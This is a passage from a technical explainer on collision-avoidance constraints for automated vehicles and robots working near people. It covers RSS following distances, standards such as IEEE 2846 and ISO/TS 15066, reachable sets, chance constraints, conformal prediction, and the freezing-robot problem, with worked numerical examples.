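*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof shows that the rule prevents collisions and is optimal within its model. The paper then translates the verified model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof, and uses monitors to report where a simulated car departs from the model. These results are good reason to trust the mathematics, but no proof can show that a real lead car will brake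 at no more than 8 m/s².

The proof also assumes correct perception. If the software overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s in the example, it calculates a gap of 35.1 m, which is 5 m too short. If it misses the car, it doesn't calculate a gap at all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately and propose reducing them with redundant sensors. The constraint alone would not have helped the Teslas that lost track of vehicles ahead in glare and fog.

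### Who chooses the limits

The guarantee holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits, so engineers have tried to standardise those limits. The standard IEEE 2846, published in April 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that designers of automated driving systems must consider. A slide presentation from IEEE (2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as behaviour that is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. For a car following another vehicle, the designer must assume a limit on how hard the vehicle in front will brake. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the designer must assume limits on the pedestrian's speed, response time and how quickly they can change direction.

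The standard names these quantities but lets the designer choose their values. At the time of its presentation, the working group could find only two relevant figures in regulation. German rules allowed an automated vehicle to assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², the value in the table above. An international regulation on automated lane keeping classed any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

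Published figures for pedestrian speed vary widely. The group's review of 30 technical documents includes average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s at crossings and a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running into the road, which is roughly a champion sprinter's top speed. In two seconds, a pedestrian would cover less than 4 m at the walking speeds and about 25 m at the maximum. A vehicle that allowed for the maximum would have to slow down for almost everyone on the pavement.

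Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to extract limits from recorded traffic. This is better than guessing, but recordings may miss the rarest manoeuvres, which a worst-case limit most needs to cover. IEEE published guidance on choosing and validating values in a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024. According to the scope statement in IEEE's *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the main standard excludes perception and prediction errors and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system, so a company can follow it and still choose poor values.

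### Reachable sets

RSS can use simple formulas because it treats motion along the road and motion across it separately. A more general method is to calculate a reachable set for every road user, as planners do for hidden pedestrians. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s can brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second, it will be between 16 and 21 m further on. After two seconds the range is 24 to 44 m, and after three it is 25 to 69 m. An autonomous vehicle is safe from this car if its planned position at each moment is outside the car's set for that moment, with room for the size of both vehicles.

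In three seconds the set grew from a point to a stretch of road 44 m long, and sideways motion also widens it. In dense traffic, such sets soon cover the whole road. Set-based prediction shrinks them using facts about roads and traffic law. The software might assume that cars don't reverse on a motorway or drive far above the speed limit, and drop an assumption for any car seen violating it. It can also recalculate the sets many times a second and require only that the vehicle always have a way to stop, rather than a path that stays clear indefinitely.

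These forward sets treat the vehicle's plan as fixed while everyone else moves in the worst possible way. In reality the vehicle can react. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability accounts for this by treating the encounter as a game between the vehicle and an opponent who is trying to hit it. Let l(x) be the gap between them in state x, negative if they overlap, and let V(x,t) be the smallest gap that will occur between time t and a final time T if both play their best. At the end, V(x,T) = l(x). The software works backwards from there by solving

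∂V/∂t + min{0, max_u min_d ∇V·f(x,u,d)} = 0

Here f describes how the state changes. The vehicle chooses its control u to keep the gap large, and the opponent chooses its control d to shrink it. Wherever V is negative, the opponent can force a collision. Everywhere else, the solution also provides an action that keeps the vehicle safe, which the next stage of the method can enforce.

V is hard to compute because the usual method stores it on a grid with one dimension for each state variable. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables require a million values (4 megabytes at 4 bytes each) and six require a trillion (4 terabytes). Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the same growth for planning on a grid. A car's position, speed and acceleration in two directions make up six variables. Even with only 10 values for each, one car has a million possible states and k cars have 10^(6k).

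Engineers therefore tend to solve the game in advance for two vehicles, using only their relative position, heading and speeds, and the vehicle looks up the answer while driving. The best way to avoid one car may then lead into the path of another, which is the problem RSS was designed to avoid.

### Robots working near people

Factories use the same reasoning to keep robot arms away from workers. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance between a person and the robot, and the robot must slow down or stop before that distance falls below a protective limit. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 set out the method in 2016. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, absorbed the specification and moved its distance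 formulas into a mandatory annex. The companion standard for robot manufacturers excludes consumer products and service robots that deal with the public.

Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, give the protective distance as

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person can move before the robot has stopped, S_r is how far the robot moves while the system reacts, and S_s is the robot's stopping distance. C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r are the possible errors in the positions of the person and the robot.

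Suppose an arm moves towards a worker at 1 m/s, the system reacts in 0.2 s, and the arm brakes at 4 m/s². The arm stops 0.45 s after the sensor first detects the worker. If nothing measures the worker's speed, the specification uses 1.6 m/s for separations above half a metre.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's movement, S_h | 1.6 × 0.45 | 0.720 |
| Robot's movement while reacting, S_r | 1 × 0.2 | 0.200 |
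| Robot's braking, S_s | 1²/(2 × 4) | 0.125 |
| Reach and position errors, C + Z_d + Z_r | assumed | 0.250 |
| Protective distance, S_p | | 1.295 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person walking. Unlike a car in traffic, the robot can't rely on the other party to stop.

The formula can also give the robot's maximum speed at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses it this way to limit how fast the robot may move towards a person. With the values above, the arm may approach at up to 1.75 m/s when the person is 2 m away and up to 0.63 m/s when they are 1 m away. At 0.57 m it must not approach at all. Because the robot slows smoothly instead of halting as soon as someone crosses a line, it can keep working while they walk past.

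Small changes in the inputs can make a large difference. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates an example distance of 0.236 m for the UR10e, a common robot arm, before allowing for reach or for error in the person's position. It assumes an arm speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, and a stop within 0.1 s and 50 mm. But steady braking from 5 m/s in 0.1 s takes 250 mm, and the specification assumes that people move at 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre. These two corrections double the distance to about 0.48 m. The 4 milliseconds also covers only the robot's control loop, and a camera system that has to find a person in an image will be slower.

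Bricher and Müller tested such a camera system on a screwing task. Their software located individual body parts and let the robot move faster when nobody was close, which cut the time per task by up to 15 per cent compared with conventional safety equipment. At close range the robot could still touch a person, but only at a speed that should not injure them. Bricher and Müller measured the delay of each vision method for 300 seconds and used the longest they found. That is a reasonable test for a research prototype, but a longer delay could still occur. They say the system is not certified.

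### When someone exceeds the limits

Real road users don't always stay within the limits a designer assumes. If the car in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops in almost no distance, and the safe gap in the earlier example rises from 40.4 m to 65.4 m. The rear car may still avoid a crash with a gap of 40.4 m, because the formula assumes that it accelerates for half a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s². If it instead holds its speed for that half second and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 35 m.

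A cautious assumption can make up for a mistake in another, but only when conditions are better than the designer assumed. On a slippery road where the brakes can deliver at most 4 m/s², the rear car would reach the wreck at about 12.5 m/s.

Uber's software in Tempe assumed that "other" objects stayed still, which amounts to a speed limit of zero, and the woman exceeded it by walking. A limit at or above her walking speed would have put the SUV's path inside her reachable set as soon as the sensors detected her. But applying that limit to every unidentified object would also make a vehicle slow down for bins and signposts near the road. Designers have to make this trade-off even if they call the constraint a guarantee.

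### Too much caution

The opposite complaint is that worst-case gaps are too large to be practical. A lane of 5 m cars at 20 m/s, each keeping the 40.4 m gap, carries about 1,600 cars an hour. With a one-second gap of 20 m, it would carry 2,880. Human drivers often keep a gap closer to 20 m, and they will pull into a 40 m space ahead of an automated vehicle, which must then drop back again.

*ScenePilot* (2026) describes the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and argues that this suits driving on the road but not searching for difficult test cases. It therefore derives a smaller distance from physical limits. The difference can be large. If both cars in the example brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car doesn't accelerate, it needs only the 10 m it travels while responding. The other 30 m is there in case the rear car accelerates or brakes weakly.

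Two points partly answer this complaint. A carmaker that can prove its brakes will deliver 6 m/s² on a dry road may use a 22 m gap with no loss of rigour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also intend the constraint for extreme cases and expect the ordinary planner to drive so that it rarely applies. Keeping it rare also matters for comfort, because RSS doesn't restrict the car just above the minimum gap, but just below it the car must soon brake at 4 m/s², which passengers and following drivers will notice.

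### Limits that adapt

A fixed limit has to suit every driver, from the calmest to the most aggressive, on both dry roads and ice. Researchers have recently tried to tighten the limits to fit the current situation.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) adjusts the RSS distance to the road surface and the visibility, which a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text together) assesses from the scene. The vehicle's assumed braking becomes the smaller of its mechanical limit and μg, where μ is here the friction of the road and g is 9.81 m/s². The method then adds a margin for poor visibility:

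Δ = (d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

Here v is the vehicle's speed and o is how well it can see ahead, where 1 is a perfect view. The constants d₀ and τ set the size of the margin, and α, which is at most 1, controls how quickly the margin grows as the view worsens. With d₀ = 5 m, τ = 0.5 s, α = 0.5 and a speed of 20 m/s, a drop in o from 1 to 0.96 already adds 3 m, and a drop from 1 to 0.75 adds 7.5 m.

This is a sensible way to account for weak perception in a formula that otherwise leaves it out, but the limit now depends on another perception system. In the earlier example, a friction of 0.7 gives a gap of 17.4 m and a friction of 0.3 gives 60.2 m. If the model estimates 0.7 on a road where the friction is 0.3, the vehicle follows at less than a third of the distance it needs.

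In *Safe and Non-Conservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Yang, Zheng and colleagues adapt the assumed acceleration limits to each driver. Their software starts with an ellipse that estimates the accelerations a nearby driver might use, with acceleration along the road on one axis and across it on the other. Whenever it observes an acceleration outside the ellipse, it enlarges the ellipse to include it. It then computes the driver's reachable set from the ellipse and plans two paths at once, one for normal progress and one that stays clear of the reachable set. They report more efficient driving and a more comfortable ride in simulations and real-world experiments.

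Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method guarantees safety in the worst case only if the first ellipse already contains the driver's worst possible behavior. But the ellipse never shrinks, so a planner that starts from the worst case gains nothing by learning. The efficiency comes from starting with a smaller ellipse and assuming that the planner will learn drivers' habits before an emergency occurs.

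In the RSS example, suppose the front driver has never braked harder than 5 m/s². A planner that uses this as the limit will follow at 25.4 m. If a child then runs out, the front driver brakes at 8 m/s², and the rear car responds as poorly as the formula allows, the rear car hits the front car at about 11 m/s. Past behaviour is a weak guide to emergency braking because people brake hardest in situations they have rarely met. It makes more sense to learn the limits for everyday behaviour, such as drifting within a lane, and to keep a fixed limit for emergency braking.

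### Blame and safety

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car will not cause a crash, but the car can still be involved in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a crossing with a red light. A car with a green light may drive at normal speed, on the assumption that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. Many careful drivers would slow down anyway if the pedestrian were a child looking at a phone.

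Another gap appears when the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary vehicle, much as happened before the Culver City crash with the fire truck. RSS lets a following car assume that the car in front is keeping its own safe distance from whatever lies ahead. Without that assumption, a car at 30 m/s would have to stay at least 45 m behind, even with very good brakes. If the car in front breaks the safe-distance rule but swerves clear, a following car that can't stop or steer away hits the stationary vehicle without having broken any rule itself.

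The main reply is that the car has a duty to avoid a crash even when someone else is at fault. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* puts this duty above lane rules, so if an object suddenly appears, the car must veer into the next lane unless that would cause another collision. This answers the objection that an RSS car would drive into someone who had broken the rules without trying to avoid them. It helps less with the pedestrian at the crossing, because the duty begins only once the situation is dangerous, and by then the car may be going too fast. The evasive plan also assumes that the other party will keep its current acceleration, so it lacks the worst-case protection of the basic rule.

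Blame also depends on the standard of driving used for comparison. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates simulated crashes, then replays each one with a reference driver in place of the automated driving system. The method attributes a crash to the system if the reference driver avoids it. The main reference driver is a model based on a United Nations standard for a competent and careful driver, and it brakes more firmly as danger grows. RSS and a second careful-driver model serve as checks on whether the verdict depends on the choice of reference.

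The comparison starts from the moment of conflict, so it doesn't test the approach speed, and neither does Waymo's model of the Santa Monica collision. Regulators can reasonably require a vehicle to meet the RSS distances as a minimum, but they would still need a separate rule for how fast it may drive past a child who has not yet stepped into the road.

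## Limits on the probability of collision

A planner that uses probabilities can give less weight to a pedestrian sprinting into the road than to one stepping off the kerb, so it can leave smaller gaps than a worst-case limit requires. But its safety depends on whether the probabilities are right.

A prediction model usually gives a most likely position for every road user at each moment over the next few seconds, and a spread around it. The spread is typically Gaussian (a bell curve in two dimensions), and a covariance matrix, Σ, gives its width in each direction. The spread widens with time, so a model might place a pedestrian to within 0.2 m half a second ahead, but only to within 1 m three seconds ahead. Other models output a set of sample paths, and the planner counts how many lead to a collision.

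The chance constraint is then

P(collision) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest probability the designer accepts. To calculate the left-hand side exactly, the software would have to add up the probability of every position in which the two bodies overlap, and repeat this for every plan it considers. Many planners use a safe distance as a shortcut.

### Enlarging the obstacle

Suppose the error in a pedestrian's predicted position is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 m in each direction. The probability that the pedestrian is really within a distance r of the prediction is

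1 − e^(−r²/(2σ²))

Setting this equal to 1 − δ and solving for r gives

r = σ√(2 ln(1/δ))

For δ = 0.01, r is 0.5 × 3.03, or about 1.5 m. The planner adds this margin to the combined radius of the two bodies and keeps the vehicle's centre outside the enlarged circle. The vehicle can then hit the pedestrian only if the prediction is wrong by more than 1.5 m, which has a probability of 1 per cent. If the error is larger in one direction than another, the circle becomes an ellipse.

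This margin is more cautious than it looks because it counts every error of more than 1.5 m as a collision, even when the pedestrian is further from the vehicle than predicted. If only errors towards the vehicle count, 99 per cent coverage requires a margin of 2.33σ, or 1.16 m. A planner that keeps the full 1.5 m holds the risk to about 0.12 per cent, an eighth of its stated limit. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) uses the elliptical version and describes it as the smallest region that gives the guarantee, but the one-directional margin is smaller and gives the same guarantee.

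### Risk per step and risk per path

Planners check for collisions at separate moments, for example at 50 steps a tenth of a second apart. The probability of a collision somewhere along the path is at most the sum of the probabilities at each step, so a limit of 1 per cent per step guarantees only that the probability for the whole path is at most 50 per cent. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves this bound for one family of planners, and it holds regardless of how the errors at different steps are related.

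The total probability of collision depends on how the errors at different steps are related. With a 1 per cent risk at each of 50 steps, independent errors would give a total of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. If a pedestrian who strays to the left stays there, the same prediction error causes most of the dangerous steps, and the total could be close to 1 per cent. Real errors are probably nearer the second case, but the planner seldom has enough information to determine how near.

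To keep the probability of collision over the whole path to at most 1 per cent, the planner can divide that limit among the steps, allowing 0.02 per cent for each. The margin then grows from 1.5 m to about 2.1 m. A limit 50 times stricter adds only 0.6 m because large errors are extremely rare in a Gaussian distribution. If people make sudden moves more often than that distribution implies, the extra distance reduces the risk much less.

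The sum also has a slightly different meaning from the probability of a crash. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) points out that limiting the sum limits the expected number of violations, so a single collision that lasts ten steps counts ten times.

A limit at each step also doesn't cover the time between steps. Shah and colleagues use steps 0.8 s apart for their longer predictions, and a vehicle at 20 m/s moves 16 m in that time. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) tested planners that apply the limit only at each step and found that they exceeded it between steps more often as the surroundings became more complex. In the most constrained environment, none of the planners' paths stayed within the limit throughout.

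### Several possible paths

A car approaching a junction might go straight on or turn left. A single bell curve fitted to both possibilities would be centred between the two paths, where the car is unlikely to go. Many predictors therefore output a mixture, in which each manoeuvre has its own probability, path and spread. The software in Tempe kept only one predicted path at a time and replaced it when the object's label changed.

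The planner still has to decide how much weight to give an unlikely manoeuvre. Suppose another car has a 5 per cent probability of turning across the vehicle's path, and a collision would be nearly certain if it did. The total probability of collision is then about 5 per cent, which exceeds a limit of 1 per cent. If the probability of the turn were 0.5 per cent, the total would be within the limit and the planner could ignore the turn.

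Shah and colleagues apply the limit separately to each manoeuvre the other car might make, however unlikely. This keeps the total probability of collision within the limit, but the vehicle leaves the same margin for a turn with a probability of 0.5 per cent as for one with a probability of 50 per cent. Their planner offsets some of this extra caution by preparing a different continuation for each manoeuvre. Only the first control action has to suit all of them, so the vehicle can slow down now and commit to a course once the other car's manoeuvre is clear.

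### Measuring the tail

A chance constraint limits the probability of contact without accounting for its severity. Suppose two plans each lead to contact in 10 of 1,000 sampled futures, but the two outlines overlap by 5 cm in the first plan and by 2 m in the second. Both plans have a collision probability of 1 per cent.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) separates them by averaging over the worst outcomes. At the 1 per cent level it is 5 cm for the first plan and 2 m for the second. A planner that requires the worst 1 per cent of outcomes to involve no overlap on average automatically satisfies the 1 per cent chance constraint as well. (Overlap is only a crude stand-in for injury, which a planner can also weigh directly.)

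The method assumes that the samples include rare outcomes in the right proportion, and 100 samples contain only one outcome from the worst 1 per cent. In *Sample-efficient risk-aware trajectory optimization leveraging maximum mean discrepancy*, Sharma (2026) reports simulated drives that used only two samples. The CVaR estimate jumped from one planning step to the next, and the car often got stuck behind an obstacle and eventually hit it. Sharma instead measures how far the whole distribution of violations is from one with no violations. Planning with this measure gave the lowest collision rate of three risk measures on nuScenes recordings, though it still depends on the predictor that supplies the samples.

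### Allowing for the wrong distribution

A distributionally robust constraint allows for errors that aren't Gaussian, because it must hold for every distribution within a chosen distance of the assumed one. A common choice is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total of probability moved times how far it moves that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 1 per cent of the probability by one standard deviation adds 0.01 standard deviations to this total.

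Small allowances have a large effect because moving a little probability into the tail is enough to cause a violation. In the earlier example, the one-directional margin for 99 per cent safety was 1.16 m. Allowing a distance of 0.001 standard deviations raises it to about 1.32 m, and 0.01 to about 1.83 m. The guarantee covers any error distribution within the chosen distance, but someone has to choose that distance, and the data rarely determine it.

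*U-OBCA* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) limits the probability of collision using the real outlines of vehicles. Many planners use circles or ellipses instead, which are quick to compute with but waste space around the corners. U-OBCA also allows for errors in both heading and position.

In one simulation, a car 4.8 m long had to park in a space of 8.4 m by 2.4 m while another object moved past. Three planners that used ellipses found no path. Wang and colleagues replayed the other planners' paths 1,000 times with random errors. A version of U-OBCA that ignored uncertainty avoided a collision in 1.4 per cent of the runs. U-OBCA itself avoided a collision in 87.0 per cent of runs when the probability of collision was limited to 10 per cent, and in 97.1 per cent when the limit was 1 per cent. The lower limit made the car wait for the moving object to pass. The other 2.9 per cent of runs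 still ended in a collision because the limit applied to each obstacle at each of 100 steps, not to the whole path.

The simulated errors were Gaussian and had the same spread as in the planner's model, so the simulation mainly tested the geometry. Trials with a robotic wheelchair were more realistic. In a bicycle lane 2.5 m wide, with a pedestrian and a moving bicycle, U-OBCA and five other planners each succeeded in all 10 runs. U-OBCA took 32 seconds on average and the others took 40 to 42, because it passed within 30 cm of obstacles while they stayed at least 67 cm away. It also parked the wheelchair every time in a gap about a metre wide that none of the others could enter. Its calculations took 0.56 s on average in the bicycle lane, which is tolerable in a wheelchair, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 11 m in that time.

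### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require the prediction errors to follow a particular distribution. The designer takes N recorded paths that were not used to train the predictor and finds the largest gap between the predicted and actual positions in each. For a permitted failure rate α, the safety radius is the k-th smallest of these gaps, where k is (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 199 paths and an α of 1 per cent, k is 198, so the radius is the second-largest gap.

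A new path will then stay within that radius of its prediction with a probability of at least 99 per cent. The guarantee covers the whole path because the radius is based on the largest error in each recording. It holds even for a poor predictor, but the radius will be large.

The method guarantees only an average failure rate over all situations. If one encounter in 20 happens at night, it could cover 99.5 per cent of paths by day and only 90 per cent at night and still meet a target of 99 per cent. Strict limits also need a lot of data. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 1 per cent takes at least 99 recordings, and guaranteeing 1 in 100,000 takes at least 99,999.

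The guarantee also assumes that new encounters resemble the recorded ones. People behave differently around a slow, cautious car than around a fast one, so if the designer uses the recordings to change how the car drives, the recordings no longer show how people behave around it. Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, calls this an endogenous distribution shift.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated the problem with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They aimed to cover 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths. A radius of about 0.54 m, calculated once and never updated, covered almost none of them. Their method starts with a large radius, gathers 1,000 new runs after each change in the car's plan, and adds an allowance for how much the next change could alter the pedestrian's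 behaviour. The radius settled at about 0.78 m and met the target of 90 per cent.

The allowance requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the car, so the method still depends on a worst-case assumption. A pedestrian who leaves the predicted area by stepping away from the car is in no danger, so lost coverage doesn't always lead to a collision. In a second simulation, with small drones that had all learned to avoid one another, no method had a collision. *When Environments Shift* (2026) extends the guarantee to surroundings that differ from the recorded ones.

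### Passing class probabilities to the planner

Keeping several labels for an object should improve the predicted spread and therefore the planner's decisions. Shah and colleagues compared two predictors with the same basic design, Trajectron++ and HAICU. Only HAICU is designed to take the probability of each class as input along with the object's movements. They trained both on recordings that include these probabilities and connected each to the same chance-constrained planner. A third predictor assumed that everyone would keep their current speed and direction.

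On the recordings with class probabilities, the best of HAICU's five sampled paths was off by an average of 0.63 m over 3 s, compared with 0.72 m for Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues then tested all three predictors in nuPlan, a driving simulation based on recorded traffic, with other road users who react to the vehicle. The table gives nuPlan's overall driving scores with standard errors. Higher scores are better.

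| Predictor | Planning 3 s ahead | Planning 8 s ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.04 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 ± 0.04 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |

At 3 s, HAICU's lead of 0.08 over Trajectron++ is barely larger than the standard error of the difference, about 0.06, so it could be due to chance. At 8 s, the lead over Trajectron++ is 0.24, more than three times its standard error, but the lead over the constant-speed predictor is still only 0.07, which could also be due to chance.

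A bigger problem with crediting this result to class probabilities is that nuPlan doesn't supply any, so HAICU ran without the input that sets it apart. Its predicted positions were also less accurate than those of Trajectron++, with an average error of 5.70 m against 4.71 m over 8 s. It did better on a measure that rewards giving high probability to the path that actually occurs. Shah and colleagues therefore credit its calibration, but the standard calibration error was nearly the same for both predictors, at 0.19 for HAICU and 0.17 for Trajectron++ over 3 s, and 0.13 for both over 8 s.

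They also multiplied the predicted covariances by factors from a quarter to five. HAICU scored best with a factor of one third, at 0.77 compared with 0.73 unscaled. That factor reduces the margin to about 58 per cent of its original size, for example from 1.5 m to 0.9 m. The vehicle made more progress, but its average time to collision fell from 3.2 to 2.4 s. With larger covariances, HAICU's score fell as low as 0.64. Trajectron++ never scored above 0.58, so its predictions had faults that changing the margin couldn't fix.

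The gain from 0.73 to 0.77 is too small to prove that HAICU was overcautious, but the experiment shows that the choice of predictor can greatly affect how the same planner performs. Testing whether class probabilities improve driving, rather than prediction, requires a simulation that includes them.

### The freezing robot

Wide margins can prevent a robot from moving. Suppose a robot has to pass a person in the middle of a corridor 6 m wide. Both have a radius of 0.3 m, and the spread of the person's predicted position grows by 0.3 m for every second ahead. Two seconds ahead, the 99 per cent margin is 1.8 m, which leaves the robot's centre a strip less than 30 cm wide on each side. Three seconds ahead, the margin is 2.7 m, and no permitted position remains. A robot that needs a complete three-second plan will therefore stand still, even though the person will take up only 60 cm of the corridor.

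A robot may stop moving because its planner finds no path that meets the limit on the probability of collision. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described this "freezing robot" problem in 2010, and a stricter limit makes it worse. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) notes that human drivers often tolerate a small risk, whereas a planner that tolerates none may find no path and stop the vehicle.

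The best-known reply is that pedestrians in a crowd step aside for one another, and they usually do the same for a robot. A predictor that treats each person as unaware of the robot overstates how much of the corridor that person might occupy. If the software predicts everyone's movements together, including their response to the robot, it finds gaps that separate predictions would have ruled out.

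Relying on people to move aside works well at walking pace, but it is risky. Someone looking at a phone won't step aside, and someone in front of a car travelling at 20 m/s may not have time to. The robot can reasonably assume cooperation when it chooses a route, provided it can still stop if nobody moves.

### When more uncertainty makes a robot bolder

Planners that calculate the probability of overlap directly, instead of enlarging the obstacle, can become less cautious as uncertainty about the obstacle's position grows. Suppose a robot plans to drive to exactly the spot where it expects a person to be, and contact occurs if their centres come within 0.8 m. If the standard deviation of the person's predicted position, σ, is 0.5 m in each direction, the collision probability is 72 per cent. It falls to 8 per cent if σ is 2 m and 2 per cent if σ is 4 m, because the person could be almost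 anywhere. With a limit of 5 per cent, the robot may therefore drive straight at the expected position when σ is large enough. Researchers call this probability dilution.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* describes simulations in which researchers deliberately induced both failures in a corridor full of pedestrians. When they overstated the uncertainty in the pedestrians' movements but understated it for the robot's own position, the robot slowed down and reached its goal in 95 per cent of runs in the most crowded scene. When they overstated both, the robot's average estimate of the collision risk halved from 1.6 to 0.8 per cent, its speed rose from 0.72 to 0.80 m/s, and it reached its goal in only 67 per cent of runs.

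They attribute the drop to dilution. That is plausible, but the setting they changed also affects how the robot estimates its position, so poorer navigation may have contributed. Either way, a designer can't make a planner safe just by inflating every uncertainty.

### Keeping a permitted plan available

Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, try to prevent freezing by dealing with the probabilities before planning begins. Their software estimates whether another vehicle intends to go straight, turn left or turn right, and forecasts a path for each intention. It then calculates the probability of collision for the most likely intention. If this exceeds 1 per cent, the software marks the area the other vehicle will sweep through as closed and gives the planner a rectangle of lane that ends before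 that area. The planner then only has to find a path inside the rectangle, which is quick and simple.

They simulated 100 encounters between two vehicles at a junction without traffic lights.

| Planner | Collisions | Reached the exit safely | Planning cycles with no permitted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Chance constraint at each step | 10% | 58% | 14.2% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 0% | 100% | 0% |

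The chance-constrained planner neither crashed nor arrived in 32 per cent of the encounters, mostly because it froze when the required clearance grew wider than the lane. Xu and colleagues also removed parts of their own method. Collisions rose to 29 per cent when the software guessed the other vehicle's intention at random, to 9 per cent when it forecast only straight-line motion, and to 5 per cent when it treated position measurements as almost perfect.

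The comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. When the chance-constrained planner found no permitted plan, it repeated its last permitted command, which led to collisions. A fallback manoeuvre such as braking to a stop might have prevented some of them. No collisions in 100 trials is also consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 3 per cent. Small robots on a 3 m by 3 m test floor avoided each other in all four scenarios, including one in which one robot zigzagged, but they passed as close as 9 cm.

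Acting on the most likely intention is the weakest part of the design. If another car has a 55 per cent chance of turning away and a 45 per cent chance of crossing the vehicle's path, the software plans for it to turn away. Xu and colleagues argue that the estimated position becomes more uncertain when two intentions are nearly as likely, which raises the calculated risk. This should help in many cases, but it doesn't guarantee that the vehicle leaves enough room for the less likely intention. Also, although the rectangle guarantees that a path exists, a fast vehicle may be unable to stop before the end of it.

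### Who should choose δ

Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues set the limit at 1 per cent, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set it at 10 per cent. These would be unacceptable as real collision rates. A vehicle that passed 50 pedestrians an hour, each at exactly the 1 per cent limit, would hit one every two hours on average. These values work in research because vehicles seldom reach the limit, the margins overstate the risk, and the planner keeps revising its path. The limit δ is therefore a software setting, and the public can learn almost nothing from it about how often the vehicle will hit someone.

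As with the braking threshold, it makes more sense to derive the limit from an acceptable collision rate. If society accepted one pedestrian collision per 10 million kilometres, and a vehicle passed five pedestrians per kilometre, the limit would be 1 in 50 million per encounter. With the same 0.5 m error, the formula gives a margin of 3 m, or six standard deviations. This margin is a guess, because nobody has measured how often pedestrians end up that far from their predicted positions.

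Regulators should choose the acceptable collision rate because other people bear much of the risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also conclude that regulators should choose worst-case limits. But regulators shouldn't fix δ, because one company may apply it to each step and another to each journey, and the same value would then result in very different levels of risk.

### When the model is wrong

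The software can only compare the limit with the collision probability its own model estimates, no matter who sets the limit. For most of the approach in Tempe, the software predicted that the woman would stay out of the SUV's lane, so a chance constraint based on that prediction would have allowed the SUV to continue.

Rare mistakes of this kind can add more risk than a strict limit allows. Suppose a planner keeps the calculated probability of collision below one in a million per encounter, but the software misjudges what a person is doing in one encounter in 10,000, and one in 20 of those mistakes ends in a collision. The mistakes alone add a risk of five in a million per encounter, which lowering δ would not reduce.

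Calibration tests compare estimated probabilities with how often the events occur. In the crowded corridor simulations, when the researchers understated both kinds of uncertainty, the robot's average estimated risk was 0.09 per cent. It was within the 0.8 m collision distance of someone for 4.8 per cent of the time, over 50 times the estimate. Even at the most cautious setting, the estimate was 1.6 per cent, while the true figure was 4.1 per cent.

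Some scores penalize this kind of overconfidence more than others. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. A planner that assigns a probability of 0.1 per cent just before a collision scores 0.998, and one that assigns 10 per cent scores 0.81, which is not much better. Log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so the same two planners score 6.9 and 2.3. Log loss is more useful for a safety constraint, because the worst error a planner can make is to assign a near-zero probability of collision to a dangerous path.

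A designer can check a claimed collision probability of 1 per cent with a few thousand encounters, but checking a claim of one in a million takes many millions, and each software update may change the probability. For risks that rare, a worst-case limit on braking or walking speed is often easier to defend, since a single recorded violation shows that the limit is wrong.

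## Enforcing the constraint while the machine moves

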